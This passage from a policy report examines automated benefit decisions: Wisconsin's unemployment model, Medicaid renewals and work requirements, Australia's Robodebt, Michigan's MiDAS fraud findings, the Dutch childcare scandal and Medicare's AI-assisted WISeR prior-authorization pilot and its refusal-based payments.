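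These rates are not directly comparable with the federal quality measure for unemployment decisions, which Ho and colleagues put at 29% to 33% error. Comparing them would make the tool look better than the staff, but the federal figure comes from reviews of finished decisions and includes procedural faults, such as an inadequate explanation to the claimant. A correct decision can therefore fail the review. Wisconsin's figure is a forecast about holds, and removing a hold does not always lead to a payment. The tool also handled only the cases where its confidence was highest, and staff handled the rest. In a fair comparison, staff and the model would decide the same holds, and an expert would check both.

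The auditors thought some ineligible people had probably been paid. They also reported that payment errors caused by the department had increased since it introduced the model. The department pointed to other possible causes, including new programmes, inexperienced staff and the high number of claims. It had stopped using the model by June 2022, according to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Unemployment Reserve Fund* (2023).

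### Why automate only approvals?

Wrongly approving a claim costs the agency money, but wrongly denying one may leave a family without rent or medicine, and the family then has to notice the mistake and appeal. If the agency automates only approvals, the software's own errors fall mainly on the agency, which can bear them more easily than a family can. A valid claim that the software fails to recognise still goes to a caseworker.

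How sure should the agency be before it approves a claim automatically? Let q be the chance that the claim is valid, L the loss from a wrong payment, r the cost of having a caseworker review the claim, and d the harm that the delay causes. If the agency approves without review, its expected loss is (1 − q)L. If it reviews the claim, the cost is r + d. Automatic approval is therefore better when

(1 − q)L < r + d.

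Suppose a wrong payment costs $2,000, a review costs $40 and the delay does $50 worth of harm. The chance of error, 1 − q, must then be below 90/2,000, or 4.5%, so q must exceed 0.955.

By that standard, Wisconsin's tool released too many claims, since its lowest weekly projected error rate in the audited period was 5.5%. But $50 is far too low an estimate of the harm from delay in December 2020. At an error rate of 23%, the expected loss is $460 per claim, so automatic release would have been worthwhile if the delay did more than $420 of harm, which is plausible for someone who had gone weeks without income. As the backlog shrank, the case for accepting so many errors weakened, and the agency did become stricter. It reported projected error rates of 2.2% to 4.1% from mid-September 2021, which would meet the original standard.

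By the same reasoning, automatic denials need much stronger evidence. If a wrongful denial does $5,000 of harm and a review costs $40, the agency should skip the review only when the claim has less than a 0.8% chance of being valid, and few claims are that clear-cut.

The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Reviewers miss errors too.** If they catch only 80% of invalid claims, a review prevents less loss, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.955 to 0.944.
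- **The agency has to know q.** A confidence score of 0.95 is a 95% chance only if such predictions turn out right 95% of the time, and an agency can find that out only by checking. A batch with a low average error rate can also contain some very doubtful claims.
- **Fraudsters adapt.** Once they learn what the software approves, they can submit thousands of claims that fit, and q falls for all of them at once.
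- **The claimant may have to repay.** Wisconsin law did not allow the state to collect overpayments caused by the department's own error. Where the law does allow it, a wrong approval can become a debt the family didn't expect.
- **Some groups may wait longer.** People with irregular work or incomplete records are harder to approve automatically, so they are more likely to end up in the slow queue.

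Medicaid already automates both renewals and case closures, but the rule for closures is much harsher. When TEDS renews someone from existing data, it works like Wisconsin's tool, since anyone it can't renew gets another chance to prove eligibility. When TEDS closes a case because no form has arrived, it decides against the person without that protection. A state could keep the automatic renewals and have a person check each case before closing it.

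### Who exercises judgement when software decides

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that automation moves discretion, the room for judgement that the law leaves to officials, from caseworkers to the people who design the system. Officials once met claimants and decided each case. Computers first guided officials through fixed questions, and later decided routine cases such as student grants and traffic fines without them. Interpreting the law became the job of the lawyers, managers and programmers who turned it into code. Bovens and Zouridis worried that legislatures and courts had little control over these people, and that rigid rules would treat unusual cases unjustly.

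Tennessee fits this account well. The court found that one official, TennCare's director of member services, had the final say on the design of TEDS and still decides on updates. Her decisions affect far more people than any caseworker's. But caseworkers kept some discretion, since some people's coverage depended on whether a worker looked hard enough for a missing marker.

In Wisconsin, managers made the important judgement of how many wrong payments to accept in return for speed. They accepted projected error rates above 20% in December 2020 and mostly around 10% in the next two months. Accepting those rates may have been sensible, but it was a policy decision about public money. The auditors found that the agency had set no maximum error rate in advance, so no error rate would have required managers to reject a batch.

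Moving discretion to designers also has advantages. A coded rule treats people in the same position alike, and an auditor can read it. The Tennessee plaintiffs could challenge one system on behalf of everyone it affected, which is much harder when hundreds of caseworkers each make their own mistakes. But these advantages depend on outsiders being able to see the rules, and Davis had to sue to see them.

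### Medicaid's new work requirements

States are about to make many such design decisions in a hurry. The same July 2025 law that cut SNAP gives them until 1 January 2027 to start requiring many adults on Medicaid to show that they work, study or volunteer, generally for 80 hours a month, or that they are exempt. The requirement applies to adults covered through the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, a group of about 20 million people. From the same date, states must renew these people's coverage every six months instead of every year.

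CMS's *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the federal rule published in June, sets out who must comply, which activities count, who is exempt and what a state must do before it treats someone as noncompliant. It requires states to use data that allow auditors to check their decisions, but gives states flexibility where the law permits. Designers will have to code both the federal rule and each state's choices.

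If the warehouse worker with the seven-year-old son is in the expansion group, she is exempt, because the requirement applies to parents only once their children are 14 or older. But the software needs a record that the boy lives with her. If it has put him in the wrong household, as TEDS did with some people, it will look for proof of her hours, which change every week. Someone has to decide which months' wages it checks and whether it searches other records before sending her a letter. In the half of states that run Medicaid and SNAP on one eligibility system, the software could look for her son in her SNAP file. A designer who leaves out that step creates paperwork for her, and she may lose coverage if she misses the deadline.

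Better data would avoid some of this, but people have to provide it. Louisiana has tested an app that lets people on Medicaid share their payroll records. Route Fifty's *States continue to explore solutions to federal rule changes for public benefit* reports that the state texted more than 13,000 people about it and that only 7% had signed up by October 2025.

Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) summarises an article by Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy on which parts of checking eligibility suit AI. They think it can check facts such as a county's unemployment rate, read pay slips and doctors' notes, and approve clear cases in large numbers. They are more cautious about "medical frailty", an exemption for people whose serious or complex health conditions significantly impair their ability to work or volunteer. A designer could replace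 the judgement about impairment with a list of diagnoses, which would be quick to apply but would miss people who are too ill to work and have no recent diagnosis on file.

Only Arkansas and Georgia have put Medicaid work requirements into practice, so a model like Wisconsin's would have little data to learn from. For the same reason, Wisconsin did not use its model for a new pandemic programme. States will therefore have to rely mainly on written rules and on AI that reads documents. Six state agencies have committed to using AI tools for the new requirements, and 21 more are considering doing so. Thirty states plan to keep their existing vendors, and 16 of them use a company whose earlier Medicaid systems led to complaints to the Federal Trade Commission.

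Mello and Nagireddy also expect that states using predictive tools will have to choose which error to minimise. A strict threshold will end coverage for more people who qualify, while a lenient one will keep covering more people who don't and expose the state to federal enforcement. That enforcement raises L in the formula, which pushes states to demand more proof.

Automatic approval will not remove the need for staff. Two renewals a year for 20 million people means 40 million checks. If 80% of them could be settled with data, 8 million would still need a form, a document or a caseworker every year. Brooks and colleagues say it is unclear whether states will have to change their automatic closure systems for the new requirements. If states leave them unchanged, some people who work enough hours will lose coverage because their proof arrived late or nobody had opened it yet.

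## Automatic findings of debt and fraud

Closing a case automatically ends a family's help, while an automatic finding of debt makes the family repay help it received years ago, and a finding of fraud adds a penalty. Australia and Michigan both automated such findings in the 2010s in nearly the same way. Software compared what people had reported with employers' wage records and treated a difference as proof of an overpayment unless the person could show otherwise. If the person didn't answer in time, the software issued a demand, and the agency could then take money from their benefits, wages or tax refund before any official had looked at the evidence. Claimants therefore paid for the software's errors, whereas Wisconsin's tool could only release payments, so its own errors cost the state money.

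### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt was a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

The department had compared benefit records with tax data for years. It used to pick about 20,000 files a year with large differences between the two and give them to compliance officers, who contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact wages. Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 differences from three tax years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

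Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but an employer could report a single total for the whole year. The software filled the gap by dividing the total evenly over the period the employer had given. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The software calculates

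A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 per fortnight.

She now appears to have hidden A$500 of income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in all. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 each time. That makes a debt of A$2,600, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to A$2,860, even though she owes nothing.

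The department asked people to check the income figure online first, but this safeguard could itself produce a debt. The woman in the example might see A$13,000 for the year, recognise it as correct and confirm it. Nobody warned her that the software would then spread the amount across the year, including the months when she had no job.

Many people never replied to the department's letters. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% made contact. The department wrote to old addresses about income from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

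Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, analysed the department's data for the Royal Commission. He told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought "they can't possibly have done that".

Counts of the people affected vary because some include everyone alleged to owe a debt and others only those who paid. The minister who later oversaw the agency spoke of A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

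The Australian government has since refunded or cancelled the Robodebt debts. A first class action paid out about A$112 million in 2022. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, with the first payments due between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each, based on Garbutt-Young's figures in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but Garbutt-Young puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

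### What Australian officials knew

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be lawful because the law required actual fortnightly income. Ministers were told in a February 2015 briefing that the scheme would need new legislation. But by early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March.

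The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when newspapers were running many stories about people with plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman found that the system was operating lawfully. Averaging continued until the government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, rejected aspects of it in September 2019.

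The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised the proposal's development as minister and later became prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal court.

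### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked in a 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's file and an employer's records, it sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If she missed the deadline, the agency's rules required a finding that she had intentionally lied or concealed information. Some answers led to the same finding even if she also said she had not meant to mislead anyone. MiDAS could not determine intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

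It then sent notices demanding the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could intercept her tax refunds, and the agency could take part of her wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. Her former employer said that she had quit. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, which led MiDAS to post a questionnaire to her online account. She no longer read messages from the agency and didn't answer. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. It reversed the finding in 2017.

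MiDAS also had the same flaw as Robodebt, on a smaller scale. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the software spread them evenly over every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported no income for some weeks. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also pointed to a major fault in how the $47 million system imported data, so it often accused people without all the relevant information.

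Much of the harm came from choices the agency made before anyone wrote the code. A consultant advised it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and to remove questionnaire answers that led to findings of no fraud. The consultant also proposed that an examiner review each decision the system recommended, though an examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. The agency fully automated the decisions instead.

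According to a 2021 ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, an agency lawyer testified to having unsuccessfully advised against the fraud rules. The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Labor Department warned that an automated system is not allowed to make such findings. The director replied that her staff could find no such limit in the rules.

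### Where the 93% error rate comes from

The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review in 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the state had re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases then attributed to the system and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The usual figure of 40,000 people accused comes from an interim count in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Ho and colleagues combine the two figures, as many accounts do.

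The agency finished its review in August 2017, and both figures changed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) counts 49,910 people. It also separates the cases the computer had decided from those it had passed to an investigator:

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial review, 2016: decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
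| Full review, 2017: decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, 2017: started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review left out another 4,955 cases that had been settled on appeal.

According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had still been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. This account deserves some caution because the agency was judging its own past decisions. Even if it is right, the agency should have asked these people only to repay the overpayment, without adding a fraud penalty of up to four times that amount.

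The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that human handling helped, but it doesn't measure how much, because the computer did not pass cases to investigators at random. The cases they received may have had better evidence of fraud. Staff also used the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that not responding counted as fraud.

A reversal rate of 44% is still terrible. When the agency was about halfway through the staff-handled cases, it reported that 72% of the reversals so far came from spreading wages over a quarter. In those cases, a person was involved but let through the same bad inference. So the comparison supports having someone look for new evidence much more than having someone apply the program's rules by hand.

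The agency settled a federal lawsuit in 2017, agreeing to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them. The review led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. A state court approved a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people share it, or some $6,700 each. These people are a small part of the 49,910 accused, partly because a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court decision reduced the number who could claim (Michigan Attorney General, 2022).

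### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of cheating on childcare benefits and told many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over it in January 2021. An algorithm was only one of several causes, although people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error. Officials checked the applications with high scores but were not told the reasons for the scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the country's data protection authority ruled that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. The model helped determine whose applications were checked, but it did not set the size of anyone's debt and played no part in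 accusations made before 2013.

The debts were so large because of the law and how officials and judges read it. A missing signature or an unreported change in income could cost a family its entire benefit for the period. A parent who had received €10,000 and made a €200 mistake might have to return all €10,000. The 2005 law on income-related benefits had no clause allowing exceptions for hardship. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld full repayment until October 2019, when it decided that the tax authority could consider whether a demand was proportionate.

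Officials also accused people in groups. One anti-fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven after a tip from local government. A judge found no fraud in 2012, and later visits to 16 childminders also found no evidence of it. In April 2014 the tax authority nevertheless classed 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual nationality. In many such investigations, the team assumed 80% of the parents were guilty, without data to support the figure. Parents whom officials labelled grossly negligent could not use the standard repayment plan, which would have written off whatever they still owed after two years.

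Removing the model would not have saved the Eindhoven parents, because officials had chosen their agency themselves. A milder law would have saved many parents from ruin even if the model had still picked them out unfairly, because a small mistake would have led to a small correction. The model probably had more influence on which parents were harmed than on how severe the harm was.

### Would better AI have prevented this?

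The software in Australia and Michigan was simple even for its time. The judge in Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". One could reasonably argue that these scandals show the harm of automating bad policy and are weak evidence about language models or AI agents. That argument applies less to the Dutch case, because the Dutch model learned from data, as modern systems do, and an official reviewed the cases it selected.

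A current language model could avoid some of the faults of Robodebt and MiDAS. Robodebt's software sometimes counted the same wages twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, a mistake a current model would rarely make. A language model could also read a claimant's own account of what happened, which MiDAS's multiple-choice form mostly left out. It could explain a debt in plain words, whereas Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

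AI would help most by gathering evidence. Australia's old method was more accurate but slow, because a compliance officer had to contact people and employers. An AI agent could write to hundreds of thousands of employers, read the payslips they sent back and drop every case in which the difference disappeared. That would remove much of the financial reason for averaging. It wouldn't settle every case, since some Australian employers had gone out of business and Michigan's agency often struggled to get weekly wages from employers.

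For those remaining cases, a better model would not help much. An annual total of A$13,000 could be 26 equal payments, 13 payments of A$1,000 or one large payment, and the total doesn't show which. A model trained on other people's payslips might guess well and so produce fewer false debts. But whether someone owed a debt legally depended on what that person earned in each fortnight, and a good guess based on similar people is not evidence of that. A more accurate system could also be harder to challenge, because the agency would point to its accuracy whenever someone disputed a debt.

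Treating silence as an admission of debt is a separate mistake. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, of whom 200 owe money, and 60% of people don't reply, whether or not they owe anything. Then 120 people who owe money and 480 who don't stay silent. If the agency raises a debt against everyone who is silent, 80% of those debts are false, the same as the share of people the software wrongly flagged. Silence is evidence of debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't, and an agency that writes to old addresses has little reason to assume that. A better model would flag fewer innocent people, but an unopened letter still wouldn't be evidence against the people it did flag.

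Better AI would not have supplied the missing legal authority either. The department's own lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging conflicted with the law, and officials left that advice out of the Cabinet proposal. An AI system might well have spotted the same conflict, but officials could have left out its warning just as easily. In Michigan, the consultant saw staff's reluctance to find fraud as a problem to fix. Replacing the staff with software removed that reluctance, some of which was probably justified.

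Speed would also remain a danger. In September 2016 Robodebt went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, although nobody had properly evaluated the trial. About three months later, the newspapers were full of reports of wrong debts. At that rate, the department could have sent around 250,000 letters by then. A more capable system could send them faster, and if its mistakes were less obvious, it might run for longer before anyone stopped it.

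Australia would have avoided most of its false debts, even with the same software, if an official had been required to confirm each person's actual earnings before any money was collected. There was usually time for such a check. In a 2023 ruling published by FindLaw as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court noted that Michigan did not take money from the four remaining plaintiffs until months or years after it had sent them notices.

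## AI review of medical coverage in Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. In January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). It requires advance approval, or a check before payment, for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies carry out the reviews with the help of AI and earn a share of what Medicare saves from their refusals.

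The services include steroid injections for back pain, neck fusion surgery, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) explains that CMS chose non-emergency services that other insurers already review in advance and that have published coverage rules. About 6.4 million people in the six states have traditional Medicare. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, found that only about 207,500 people there received one of the services in 2024.

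### How a company decides a request

Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor in Ohio who wants to give a Medicare patient a steroid injection sends a request and the patient's records to the company that reviews requests in Ohio, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare's claims. The company first checks that the request is complete. If the patient's Medicare number is missing, the company dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the injection.

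If the request is complete, the company uses its software and clinicians to compare the records with Medicare's coverage rules. It can then approve the injection, and the approval lasts 120 days. If the request doesn't seem to meet the rules, one of the company's clinicians must review it before the company can refuse it. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

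After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. But before anyone can file a formal Medicare appeal, the doctor has to give the injection anyway, send the bill and wait for the contractor to deny it. A clinic might risk not being paid for an injection, but not for an implant that costs thousands of dollars.

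The doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient. The contractor then holds the bill while the company asks for the records and decides whether Medicare should pay.

### Is this assistance or delegation?

Approvals can be fully automated, because the guide requires a clinician's review only before a refusal. CMS hoped for fast approvals, and the notice that launched its pilot, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), cites private plans that approved some requests almost instantly when the coverage rules were clear.

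Clinicians use the software as an assistive tool when deciding refusals. CMS states on its website that licensed clinicians determine all recommendations for non-payment, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). Wisconsin's unemployment agency similarly let its model release payments but not deny them. How much the clinicians' review protects patients depends on how readily they defer to the software (automation bias) and how much time they have for each file.

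But the clinician works for the company, so from the government's side WISeR is a form of delegation. The Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (May 2026) concludes that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regional contractors to the companies, because the contractors must follow the companies' decisions. This is well short of full delegation, because CMS still audits the companies and left Medicare's coverage rules and appeals process unchanged.

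The regional contractors are private insurers, not civil servants, so CMS has moved this work from one group of private companies to another. The second group uses newer technology, and CMS pays it differently. CMS pays the regional contractors the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

### What a refusal is worth

CMS pays the company for a refusal that stands, and nothing for an approval. The payment for refusing a request is

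payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × m.

B is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently spent in that area when a patient received the service. The discount, d, is the share of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the companies started. The company's share is 25%, although some earlier accounts give a maximum of 20%. The multiplier, m, depends on the company's quality scores, including those for accuracy and speed.

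KFF puts the average cost of a nerve stimulator service at $17,200 in 2024. If that is the benchmark, the discount is 5% and the company has a full quality score, refusing one request earns it

$17,200 × 0.95 × 0.25 × 1 = $4,085.

The company loses this payment if the doctor resubmits within 120 days and succeeds, or if someone wins an appeal after the contractor denies the bill. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that the design discourages bad refusals. The company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and it bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission.

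That argument works better for cheap services than for expensive ones. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 100 stimulator requests. Doctors resubmit 80 of them successfully, at a cost to the company of $150 per review, and give up on the other 20. The company earns 20 × $4,085 = $81,700 and spends $12,000 on the extra reviews, for a net gain of $69,700. If the service were an injection with a benchmark of $400, the company would earn only $95 for each abandoned request, or $1,900 in total, and would lose money after spending the same $12,000 on reviews.

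A poor quality score is a weak deterrent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records about the pilot and found that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A company whose payments were cut by the full 10% would still gain if bad refusals raised the number of refusals it was paid for by more than about 11%. CMS can also impose stronger penalties by demanding a corrective plan, withholding payment altogether or removing the company from the pilot. The effect of these penalties depends largely on whether CMS's audits find bad refusals and whether it acts on them.

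This shows that the formula rewards a company when a doctor gives up on a valid request for an expensive service. It does not prove that any company has refused requests in order to make money.

### Approval rates and waiting times

In Texas, the reviewing company initially approved about 62% of requests, and the rate rose to 84% after a physician's review. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites these figures from the Washington Post and warns that they cover a short period in one state. Healthcare Dive reports that private Medicare plans approved 92% of requests at least in part, but those plans review a much wider range of services.

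The Texas figures imply that 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, or 58%, later succeeded. If the 62% reflects the software's output alone, then clinicians overruled most of its negative suggestions before any refusal went out, so the software was poor and the human check was working. If clinicians had already confirmed the first refusals, then doctors had to contest them to get them reversed, and either the check had failed many patients or the first requests had lacked documents. Published accounts describe the second step differently, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

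Approval rates were lower in Washington. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, published by the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, which wants to end WISeR, reports that one contractor approved only 47% of the requests it decided there up to 30 March. EFF's records show that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months.

Washington's hospitals also reported long waits. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* puts the average wait for a response at 15 to 20 days for the University of Washington's hospitals, where almost 100 patients were waiting for injections. In an April survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. The report is inconsistent about whether this is the time until approval or until the procedure.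 Independent figures would be better, because Cantwell opposes the pilot and hospitals lose income when it refuses a service, but the government's own records also show serious delays.

### What the government's records show

One internal status report obtained by EFF mentions a request that went unanswered for 83 days. The records also contain warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters and the companies' replies:

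| Company | Problem CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and a late start; said the clinical reviews were unaffected |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the released records |
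| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extended deadline | No written reply in the released records |

Most of these failures are administrative. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it had not fully tested its software. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS would not delay the start. Yet in March, doctors in Ohio described patients in tears from pain and waits of more than six weeks for the tracking number that each request needs. Medicare's claims system generates that number, so at least some of the delay was not caused by an AI's assessment of the patient.

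The cause of a delay makes little difference to the patient. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington, waited more than seven weeks for approval of a steroid injection, including almost four weeks after Virtix refused the first request. He could not drive or leave the house, and he cancelled an anniversary cruise. The company eventually approved the injection, so a count of final refusals would not include his case.

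Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone permanently lost care they needed. They show that CMS supervised the companies and set deadlines, but it did so after the pilot had begun, when patients were already waiting.

### Were the services wasteful?

The case for reviewing these services is strongest for skin substitutes. KFF found that traditional Medicare's spending on them grew from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, and federal inspectors had reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud. There is also good reason to question some of the other services. In a 2002 trial, for example, Moseley and colleagues found that washing out or trimming an arthritic knee through a small incision relieved pain no better than a sham operation.

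However, most of the growth in spending on skin substitutes came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not lower. CMS addressed prices separately in January 2026 by setting a flat national rate of about $127 per square centimetre, down from an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expects the change to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. That leaves WISeR mainly reviewing other services. Of the people nationwide who received a listed service in 2024, 86% had treatment for orthopaedic pain. Spending on the listed services other than skin substitutes had risen only 6.6% in five years.

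The pilot has reduced the number of services people receive. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in JAMA by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the remaining services fell by 19.5%. Use of procedures that CMS had planned to include but had not yet added did not change significantly, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. This makes it more likely that the approval requirement caused the fall.

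Neprash said that she and Barnett can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports that the drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, while the drop in other services barely changed. Some of the early drop in injections was therefore probably due to disruption or delay. A lasting drop could mean that doctors stopped offering poor treatments or gave up requesting approval for good ones.

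CMS could find out by having independent specialists review a random sample of refused requests and of cases where the doctor gave up. CMS says that it audits the companies, and members of Congress have asked when it will publish the results, according to Healthcare Dive. It also plans to let doctors become exempt if they submit at least 10 requests and have 90% approved, with the first exemptions due in July 2026.

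### The pilot's legal and political position

GAO also found in May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which CMS should have sent to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was guidance and did not change what Medicare covers. GAO replied that a new decision-maker, new technology and a new way of paying for reviews could all affect whether a claim succeeds. It did not decide whether the companies' reviews were accurate.

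The finding let Democrats seek a vote on repeal under a special procedure. The Senate rejected repeal 46 to 50, along party lines, on 16 July (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on federal money for WISeR, but the spending bill containing it stalled.

The pilot is still running in early December. Federal funding expires on 11 December, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects a short extension into early 2027. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. House Democrats have made blocking WISeR a priority for their first 100 hours, according to Legal 500's *5 Things To Know About Healthcare Policy After The Midterms* (2026), but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

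### Prediction tools in Medicare Advantage

WISeR's methods come from Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. Medicare Advantage covers more than 35 million people, and 99% of them are in plans that require prior authorization for some services. The Congressional Research Service cites 1.8 prior authorization decisions per member in 2023, compared with 0.01 per person in traditional Medicare. Insurers also have a stronger financial incentive to refuse care than WISeR companies do. The government generally pays an insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer keeps most of what it saves by refusing care, while a WISeR company gets at most a quarter of the savings.

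The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient leaving hospital with records of earlier patients and predicts how long she will need care in a nursing home or similar facility. Families who sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 allege that the company used the prediction to decide when to stop paying, even when the patient's doctors said she needed more care. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

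Such a prediction has the same weakness as Robodebt's averages, because it can't show whether a particular patient can walk to the bathroom yet. WISeR's companies are at least supposed to compare each patient's records with a written coverage rule.

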